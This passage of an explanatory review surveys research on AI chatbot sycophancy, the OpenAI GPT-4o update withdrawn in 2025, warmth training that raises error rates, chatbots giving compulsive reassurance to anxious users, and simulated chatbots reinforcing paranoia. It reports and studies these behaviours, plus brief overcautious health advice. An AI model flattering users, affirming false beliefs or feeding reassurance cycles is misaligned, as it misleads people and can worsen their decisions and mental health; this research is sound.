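The effect was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Approval still raised their feeling of being in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

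Experiment 2a tested tone separately from agreement. Half of the replies were friendly, informal and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Each style came in an approving and a disapproving version. Approval changed people's judgment, but style had no significant effect on it and didn't significantly change the effect of approval. Style also had no significant effect on people's willingness to return. But people read only one reply, so these results don't prove that tone never matters. A friendly manner might still bring people back more often and so expose them to more agreement.

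An assistant can agree with a user without sounding warm. According to Stanford University (2026), the assistants it tested rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The assistant replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. That sounds more like analysis than flattery, which may be why participants had trouble noticing when a chatbot was too agreeable.

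Participants also rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. In experiment 2b, people had a higher opinion of a reply if they believed a human had written it, but approval swayed them just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI. Approval had more effect on those who saw the adviser as objective.

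### What a single conversation can't show

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter about these findings, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments established cause and effect but questioned the human baselines, which were highly rated online comments and expert responses. These may not reflect real social interactions, Meng argued, because people are likely to flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that no single baseline can be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had got similar results with judgments from online crowdworkers. Meng's objection matters for the original paper's claim that chatbots affirm users more often than humans do, but it does little to weaken the three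 experiments, which randomly assigned people to one reply or another.

A more serious problem is that the experiments compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and report that people often read neutral replies as tacit approval. They also had no comparison group that asked nobody. The approving replies may have made people more stubborn, or the disapproving ones may have made them more contrite, and the results don't show how much each effect contributed. Only the first effect would mean that the sycophantic chatbot left people worse off than if they had asked nobody.

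It is also unclear who was in the right in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues say in a 2025 preprint of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants who felt justified afterwards may well have been in the right. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many people later apologised or whether any friendships suffered.

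Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, filled some of these gaps by including a neutral chatbot. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that disapproval produced part of the difference in the earlier experiments, although the two teams measured different things.

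The same researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. They were no less intellectually humble, which is some evidence against the idea that agreement steadily inflates people's confidence in their own views. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but a study of single conversations could not have detected it.

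### Why agreement can feel like warmth

The chatbots in these studies had identical instructions on tone. Yet when 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of them, they rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support (understanding and care) and on recognition of their strengths. Their ratings of the information it gave did not differ significantly. So people may experience agreement itself as warmth.

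The comparison is imperfect. Ibrahim and colleagues made the chatbot neutral by using a second step to strip validating or affirming language from its replies, which may have removed some sympathy for users' feelings along with the agreement. But if people find agreement warm, a developer who rewards replies for seeming supportive will end up rewarding agreement too.

### Training a model to be warm

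Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth changes what a model tells people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* is the journal version of their 2025 paper. They fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewrites described earlier, in which GPT-4o had made real chatbot replies warmer. Human raters found the models' replies warmer after two passes through this data than before training.

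The original and warm models answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions.

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's question included a statement of sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. It narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

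To test for sycophancy, the researchers added false beliefs to the questions, such as asking for the capital of France and suggesting it was London. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

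The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the article doesn't show how that range was calculated. It can't be the average, and probably describes the worst combinations of model and question. The models differed a lot. In one chart, the scale for GPT-4o's losses ends at about 6 points, while the scale for Qwen-32b's reaches 25. The averages are the better guide to the general effect of this training, but they would understate the effect on a model that behaved like Qwen-32b.

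### Was warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning for any purpose can damage a model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but Llama-8b kept their scores on general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become worse at everything. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar effects to warmth training, but they were weaker and less consistent.

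In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the main cause. They fine-tuned three small models on conversations from the same public collection, but added a version that kept the original replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On the test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama-8b's score fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute much of the damage to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the mostly short, factual test questions.

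Both teams may be right about the models they studied. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models with around 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran their cold control only on larger models, and the one model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest. Fine-tuning itself could therefore explain much of the damage in small models, while warmth could explain more of it in large ones.

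The models may also have learned more than a warm tone, because the rewritten replies contained more validating language as well as more empathy and informal language. A model that learns to validate feelings may easily start validating beliefs too. If so, warmth without validation might do less harm to accuracy. Another explanation, suggested by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, is that models trained on human writing may already associate kindness with agreement, because people often soften the truth to be kind.

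These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Readers respond to a warm correction much as they do to a cold one, but a model trained to sound warm seems to correct people less often. Neither study tested the whole sequence, in which warmth training leads to more agreement and that agreement leads users to make worse decisions. The warmth study relied mostly on questions with checkable answers, although it found early signs that warm models are too quick to affirm people who ask for personal advice.

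### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known case of a chatbot becoming more flattering and more agreeable at the same time. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

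OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before launching the update specifically tracked it. Some expert testers were more concerned about the update's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. So even people experienced in judging a model's behaviour noticed the change in tone more readily than the change in agreement. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and the resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

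The episode suggests that training on approval can produce flattery and agreement at the same time, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. It also isn't a direct test of warmth training, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Besides adding a reward based on users' clicks, OpenAI made better use of what the model remembered about users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI blamed the combination, but that is an early assessment rather than the result of a controlled experiment.

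OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. It also said that concerns about a model's personality could now block a release even if users rated the model well. In April, it had put good ratings ahead of such concerns.

### Can developers keep the warmth and lose the agreement?

A single reply can easily be warm and still disagree. A reply to the student whose friends had gone quiet could have said that her weekend sounded miserable and that three days of silence isn't much evidence. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy, includes 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair have the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other just agrees with the user. Getting a model to write the first kind reliably is difficult.

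Anthropic thinks test results from models it released in late 2025 reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The test had the models continue older conversations between users and Claude as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back, changed course 37% of the time, but its pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which changed course only 10% of the time.

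Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that needed correcting, so those percentages aren't success rates in the usual sense. On a different test, in which another model played a user over dozens of exchanges, both models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 could therefore be less confrontational than Haiku 4.5 and still much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1, which suggests that the trade-off is real but can differ between models.

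The company's next attempt focused on relationship guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued with Claude and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic therefore invented relationship problems in which the user criticises Claude's first answer or supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

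The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions in a stress test, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A good therapist might respond similarly, taking the worry seriously without agreeing that the texts were clingy.

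Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed, because a lot else changed between the two models. A version of Claude did the scoring. The company also reports no measure of warmth, so the results don't show whether Opus 4.7 stayed as warm as the older model or became less sycophantic partly by becoming colder.

Researchers outside the companies have had more modest results. Shi and colleagues trained small models on 4,803 examples with a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm for prompts that invited sycophancy. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, this raised Llama-8b's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, while training on the same prompts with only warm answers left it at 3.7%. The firm examples probably also taught the model to disagree, so tone alone may not explain the improvement.

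Written instructions didn't solve the problem either. With the best of the team's eight prompts, Llama-8b still chose the sycophantic answer 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%. These are small or older models, and a larger one might do better. But the results suggest that developers have to train against unwarranted agreement directly, because adjusting the tone won't remove it.

### What users lost when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

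Making a model less agreeable also has drawbacks for users. In a letter quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and harder to use. OpenAI had already run into this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Lin (2025) notes in *Your 5 is Not My 4o* that the company had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Many users praised it as more professional and capable, but others were distraught.

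*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts and found users grieving for GPT-4o as they might for a dead friend. The posts came from people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how common such grief was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. For some people the loss was mainly professional, such as a way of working that no longer functioned, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option, then retired it in early 2026.

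Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim by scoring 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The three models' empathy scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Users may still have been right, because neither newer model was the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o, and a scoring guide may not capture what a regular user would notice. But the result raises the possibility that they missed something other than empathy, such as a familiar style or more frequent agreement.

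Some evidence suggests that agreement was part of the appeal of such models. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Someone who mainly wants to feel understood therefore loses something with a less agreeable model, even if its advice is just as good.

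OpenAI tried to restore some of the warmth within weeks of launching GPT-5. According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, it promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism pointed out that the company hadn't explained how such praise differs from sycophancy. Praise is sycophantic when it isn't warranted, so a model that said "Good question" to everyone would still be flattering people.

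## Why can reassurance feed anxiety, and do chatbots do this?

A chatbot that never agreed with a mistaken user could still make some anxious people worse by reassuring them. Reassurance usually contradicts the user's fear, and it is often true, as when the door is locked or the lump is harmless. Clinicians worry about people who need to hear it again and again.

### How reassurance can keep a worry going

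The theory comes largely from work on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts, urges or images (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, like washing or checking. It is also common in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness.

Suppose a woman on her way to work suddenly thinks she left the stove on. She pictures the house burning down through her carelessness and becomes very anxious. She phones her husband, who says he saw her turn it off. Her anxiety drops within seconds, and this relief makes her more likely to phone next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant.

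The call also takes away her chance to learn. If she had waited, she might have found that the house was fine and that she could put up with not knowing. Now she can credit the call instead. By lunchtime she is doubting again, wondering whether her husband looked at the right knob.

Reassurance can also move responsibility to someone else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed a woman who would call someone into the bathroom by pretending the tap was behaving oddly. That person would then be the last to have seen the taps, so a flood would not be her fault.

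The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, is meant to break this cycle. Patients deliberately face what they fear and resist the compulsion. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026), patients learn from the difference between the disaster they predicted and what happens. A quick answer ends the uncertainty before they can notice that difference. Meta-analyses have found that the treatment greatly reduces OCD symptoms, which fits the theory. But patients also face their fears, so the treatment's success doesn't show how much they gain from going without reassurance.

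### Asking for certainty and asking for support

Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance from support by what the person wants. Someone seeking reassurance wants to feel more certain of being safe, and asks a person who may have information about the threat, as in "Is it cancer?" Someone seeking support wants encouragement or help coping with distress, as in "I'm frightened, will you sit with me?" A person giving support acknowledges the fear without returning to the question of whether the danger is real.

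The OCD patients in the study said they sought support only occasionally, usually when they felt low or hopeless. They found it helpful, and other people gave it gladly. But seven of the ten patients with health anxiety, compared with one of the ten with OCD, couldn't recall seeking support for their problem. Five of those seven regarded reassurance as a form of support. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that people with health anxiety consider their fears rational, so it makes sense to them to ask about the illness rather than how to cope with the fear.

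Asking a doctor about a new lump is sensible, and a clear answer may settle the matter. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) describes reassurance seeking as a problem only when it becomes a lasting cycle.

### How long does the relief last?

In the interviews, eight of the ten patients in each group said they sought reassurance every day and found it hard to resist. All the OCD patients usually felt better afterwards, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Both groups said the relief was short-lived. One woman with health anxiety would think of another question for the doctor as soon as she left the consulting room.

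These are detailed accounts from 20 people who already sought reassurance excessively, so they can't show how often it works for everyone else.

Stark and colleagues followed 95 people whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. The patients rated their anxiety before a consultation, straight after it, a week later and before the next appointment, and the researchers recorded what the doctors said. Anxiety fell after the consultation but had returned to its starting level by the next one.

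It isn't clear that reassurance caused even the brief fall in anxiety. Doctors gave some form of it in 97% of consultations, so there were almost no patients without it to compare, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance. Patients may have just been relieved that the appointment was over. Their anxiety may also have returned because they were nervous about the next appointment, rather than because the reassurance wore off. In response, Stark and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients' worries about illness returned despite reassurance and persisted when measured at home over a year.

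Among the patients who were most anxious at the start, those whose doctors offered a lot of unprompted reassurance, such as "you look well", tended to be more anxious by the next appointment, while those who got less tended to be calmer. Stark and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. They tested several kinds of reassurance at several points in time, which makes a chance finding more likely.

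Experiments have mostly examined what makes people seek reassurance. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) describes one in which participants felt more need to check and seek reassurance when the threat and their responsibility for it were greater. In another study the paper cites, reassurance reduced people's anxiety and increased their urge to ask for more, but people with OCD also reported a stronger urge when nobody reassured them. Neither study shows how months of reassurance affect a person's symptoms.

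Haciomeroglu's own study used questionnaires from 53 OCD patients and 591 university students and staff. Patients with more severe symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance. Her main model assumes that symptoms lead to reassurance seeking, but she notes that reassurance seeking may also worsen symptoms, creating a vicious circle. Participants completed the questionnaires only once, so the correlation can't distinguish between these two effects.

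### When relatives stop answering

Clinicians call it "family accommodation" when relatives get drawn into a person's OCD, such as by answering the same question repeatedly, joining in a ritual or helping the person avoid a feared place. Zaboski and colleagues report that symptoms often worsen when relatives do this, and that treatment often works less well. Causation could also run the other way, because a family may give in more often to someone who is more severely ill.

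Therapists commonly tell patients to stop seeking reassurance and relatives to stop giving it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare this to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. All their patients became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most said they kept asking until they got an answer, or found someone else to ask.

Researchers have therefore tried teaching relatives alternatives to reassurance. In a pilot study by Abramowitz and colleagues (2013), partners of people with OCD learned to offer support in ways the patient liked, without reassuring them or helping with rituals. This training was one part of a course of couples therapy, so the study can't show how much it contributed. According to Halldorsson and Salkovskis, most other family programmes mainly teach relatives to help with exposure exercises. Exposure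 treatment as a whole is supported by good evidence, but there is much less evidence for the advice to replace reassurance with support.

### What is known about chatbots

In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude and his colleague Golden proposed a model of how general-purpose chatbots could perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) summarises the tendencies that chatbots might reinforce as intolerance of uncertainty, reassurance seeking, avoidance and a compulsive need to know.

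In the podcast interview *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Aboujaoude told Hepburn about a patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he had to find the best possible route, departure time and price. With a chatbot, he now spends 10 to 12 hours. A travel agent would have lost patience, but the chatbot kept helping him look for something better. Aboujaoude also thinks chatbots may be causing anxiety in people who never had it before, and he is still investigating this. Cases from a clinic can show how a problem might arise, but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

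In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31, people described compulsions involving AI, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Many knew they were feeding their OCD and wanted to stop. One wrote that a web search was also reassuring but couldn't address the specifics of a worry the way ChatGPT could. Others said AI had helped them out of a spiral.

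Barkhuff's study shows that the behaviour exists and that some people find it hard to stop, but the 31 posts don't mean that 31% of people with OCD use AI this way. She searched for posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT and took the top results by relevance, so people with a problem to report were probably overrepresented. She also classified the posts alone, and the diagnoses were self-reported.

To measure what chatbots say to people who seek reassurance, Wang turned 360 Reddit posts into prompts and had four models each reply once to every prompt. One of those models, GPT-5.4, then scored all the replies. The table shows how often three kinds of behaviour appeared.

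| Model | Gave excessive certainty | Invited further discussion or analysis | Pointed out the reassurance seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 91% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 98% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96% | 1% | 23% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. One user feared the nerve disease ALS and wanted to hear that thinking about it couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly said that it couldn't, but the scoring still counted the reply as excessively certain. Even a true answer may feed the cycle, but then the problem would be answering again, not being too sure. Wang's test can't detect this because each prompt got only one reply.

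A larger test had more favourable results. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes how an AI model played vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, each lasting up to ten turns. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, concerning behaviour was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. This is some evidence that chatbots handle OCD better than other conditions. But the researchers defined their OCD users by intrusive thoughts and intolerance of uncertainty, and gave reassurance seeking to a different group, users with insecure attachment. Ten turns is also short compared with a habit of seeking reassurance that lasts for months.

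None of these studies measured whether anyone's anxiety got worse. Zaboski and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no study had yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that exposure treatment relies on. The closest evidence concerns the broader problem of dependence on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports that more dependent students were more anxious. The researchers suggest that reassurance may explain this, but they surveyed the students only once, and anxious students may instead turn to chatbots more.

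*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, supports that second explanation. In the study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worsening mental health. That counts against the idea that chatbots generally make anxious teenagers worse, though they could still harm a smaller group who use them compulsively for reassurance.

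Research on health anxiety has the same gap. Psychologists use "cyberchondria" to mean repeated online health searches that increase distress and are hard to stop. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis that found a strong correlation (0.63) between cyberchondria and health anxiety. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice from AI, cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. If chatbots have the same effect, an average across all users could hide harm to the most anxious. But *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* notes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

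### Eight questions in one evening

In an invented example, a man has had headaches for nine days. His doctor examined him on Monday and found nothing serious. At seven in the evening he asks a chatbot whether he could have a brain tumour. This is a reasonable question, and the chatbot should answer it. It can say that headaches rarely mean a tumour, that the doctor's examination is good evidence against one, and that certain new symptoms would be a reason to see the doctor again.

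Over the next three hours he asks how rare tumours are at 36, whether doctors miss them, whether the pain is worse in the morning, whether a normal eye test rules one out, whether the chatbot is sure of its first answer, and what odds it would give. At ten he asks it to just tell him he doesn't have one.

A reassuring reply might be: "You don't have a brain tumour. Your doctor has checked, and this sounds like tension. You can relax now." This is kind and very probably right, though the chatbot can't be that certain. If the clinical theory is correct, he will feel better for a while and then think of a ninth question.

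A supportive reply might be: "This sounds like a frightening evening. You've asked about this several times, and the relief hasn't lasted. Nothing you've told me has changed since you saw your doctor, so I don't think another answer will help. It's hard to go to bed without being sure, but you can do it. Is there someone at home you could sit with?" This is just as warm. It validates his fear but not his belief that he is ill, and the final question encourages him to look for support outside the chat.

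The second reply is harder to get right because his early questions look like ordinary research. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, warns that seeking reassurance from AI often looks like gathering information or asking for emotional support. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how a person knows when to stop. Someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right, rather than when the task is finished. His sixth question shows that he is seeking reassurance, because he already has the answer and wants to know if it is certain.

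The chatbot must also notice any new symptom in his questions, since refusing to discuss it could delay urgent care. But advising him to see a doctor "just to be safe" after every question isn't a safe default either, because it gives him a new reason to worry. *Position* describes two AI search tools whose answers about the complications of a medical procedure could needlessly fuel health anxiety.

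He may not welcome the supportive reply, since most of the health-anxious patients in the interviews had never sought support for their fears. He might take the reply as a refusal and open another app. The argument for replying this way is based on theory and clinical experience, not on a trial with chatbot users.

### Is a chatbot worse than a friend who gets tired?

Aboujaoude argues that friends and partners naturally limit reassurance. A partner who has answered a question about the stove three or four times eventually stops, and the person asking starts to feel embarrassed. A chatbot keeps answering without the user feeling awkward. Zaboski and colleagues add that relatives can refuse, negotiate or take part in treatment. Chatbot users can also regenerate a reply or have it rephrased until it fits their doubt exactly.

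Friends may not limit reassurance as firmly as this suggests. The OCD patients in the interviews had been ill for an average of almost 20 years, all of it before ChatGPT existed, and when refused reassurance, most asked again or asked someone else. Professionals reassure people too. For *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Frank (2026) interviewed 24 adults who reported having OCD. One said that during a flare-up it was very reassuring to hear from an expert that the symptoms didn't mean insanity.

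Using a chatbot may also spare relationships. In the earlier interviews, half the patients in each group said their requests for reassurance frustrated other people, and some people in Barkhuff's study used AI so they wouldn't have to keep asking their parents or friends. One suspected that, because the questions had stopped, friends now thought the OCD had improved. This is a relief for the friends, but they no longer know that something is wrong. Some of the interviewed patients also felt that seeking reassurance had brought them closer to people, and they could lose that closeness by asking a chatbot instead.

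A chatbot could also learn to set limits, in principle more consistently than a tired spouse. One person in Barkhuff's study reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and wouldn't give in, though another said it had encouraged their compulsions. Users can write standing instructions that tell a chatbot to decline requests for reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues warn that models follow these imperfectly, that a distressed person can open a new session, and that checking whether the instructions still work can itself become a compulsion. Developers could build in limits instead, which would require detecting repeated requests automatically. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, also recommends a stopping point for repeated checking.

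So a chatbot that answers every time is probably worse for someone whose friends would have refused to reassure them, but it may make little difference to someone whose family always does. Zaboski and colleagues propose testing this by varying how fast, certain, specific and repeatable the reassurance is while keeping the source the same. They expect these properties to matter more than whether a person or a machine answers. If they are right, a husband who instantly texts back "yes, it's off" every time would interfere with his wife's recovery as much as a chatbot would.

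## When does validation strengthen a false or harmful belief?

Unlike the man with the headaches, who wanted a chatbot to tell him that his fear was wrong, some people want it to confirm what they believe, for instance that their colleagues are plotting against them. Therapists meet such people too, and have ways to take their distress seriously without confirming the belief behind it.

### How therapists validate without agreeing

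Dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for suicidal patients, combines pressure to change with a great deal of validation. Linehan describes six levels of validation. The table applies them to an invented patient whose manager walked past her without speaking, and who is now sure she will lose her job.

| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
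| 1 | Pays close attention | Listens without interrupting |
| 2 | Reflects what she said | "He walked past, and you took it to mean your job was going." |
| 3 | Names what she hasn't said | "I wonder if you felt ashamed as well." |
| 4 | Explains her reaction by her history or biology | "Your last boss sacked you without warning, so silence scares you." |
| 5 | Says her reaction fits the present facts | "The company has just announced job cuts. Most people there would worry." |
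| 6 | Treats her as an equal who can cope with honesty | "I don't think a missed hello tells you much." |

None of these replies validates the belief that she will lose her job. The Level 4 reply explains why she is frightened without saying that she is right to be. The Level 5 reply does endorse her worry, but only because the job cuts justify it. Linehan's rule is to validate only what is valid. The mistake is going from "I can see why you think that" to "you're right".

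Validating feelings has some experimental support. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave 60 people stressful mental arithmetic, and an experimenter responded to their distress with either understanding or dismissal. Those who were dismissed had more negative emotion, faster heart rates and sweatier skin as the tasks went on. Like the experiments on taking the user's side, this one had no neutral group, and it didn't test whether anyone's beliefs changed.

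Delusions, which are fixed beliefs that people keep despite conflicting evidence, need more care. Contradicting them often doesn't work, as Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. Therapists using cognitive therapy for psychosis therefore neither confirm nor attack the belief. If a man says his neighbours are poisoning his water, the therapist might say that this sounds terrifying and ask when he first noticed it. Later they might list other explanations for the taste and agree on a way to test one. Jauhar and colleagues (2014) pooled trials and found modest benefits. The therapy reduced delusions and hallucinations by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and by less when the assessors didn't know who had received it.

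### When a helper confirms something that never happened

Recovered-memory therapy, one of the treatments on Lilienfeld's list, is the clearest precedent for a trusted helper strengthening a false belief. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists used hypnosis and guided imagery to search for forgotten abuse that might explain problems such as depression, and some treated a patient's doubts as denial. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus described a Missouri case in which a church counsellor helped a young woman "remember" that her father had raped her for years and twice made her pregnant. A medical examination later showed that she was a virgin and had never been pregnant.

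Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tested whether suggestion alone can create a memory. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events, supposedly from a relative. Three events were real, and the fourth, getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the invented event fully or in part. Getting lost is far more ordinary than abuse, so the study can't show how easily therapists implanted false memories of abuse.

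Besides agreeing with patients, these therapists often supplied the idea and then helped fill in the details. A chatbot that says only "that makes sense" does much less, but one that develops a user's suspicion into a detailed story is doing something similar.

### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user and a chatbot can build up a false belief together. The name comes from a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

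Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot affirms it, partly because its training rewarded agreement. The user becomes more confident and states the suspicion more strongly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply because each reply is based on the conversation so far. The user's own biases contribute, since people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe and can mistake a chatbot's fluent confidence for independent expertise. The researchers expect the greatest risk among people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and among isolated people, who have fewer chances to check their ideas with others.

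Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. The more paranoid a message from either one was, the more paranoid the other's reply tended to be. But no humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation therefore shows how such a loop could work, but not how often one develops between people and chatbots. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

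### Counting the same opinion six times

A little arithmetic shows how agreement can mislead someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting to get rid of him. He asks a chatbot, and it agrees that they are. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence,

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if there is a plot ÷ chance of agreement if there isn't)

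The man thinks the chatbot is a fair judge. He assumes it would agree with him 80% of the time if there were a plot and 40% of the time if there weren't, so each agreement doubles his odds. One agreement moves them from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. He asks again on other days and counts each answer as fresh evidence. Three agreements raise the probability to 47%, and six raise it to 88%.

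If the chatbot agrees with whatever he says, the chance of agreement is 100% whether his belief is true or false. The ratio is then 1, and he should still be at 10%. His arithmetic is right, but his assumption about the chatbot is wrong. Even with a fair chatbot, he would be wrong to count six agreements if it was given only his side of the same story each time, because repeating a verdict adds no evidence. He should then have stopped at 18%, after the first agreement.

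### Can a perfectly rational user be misled?

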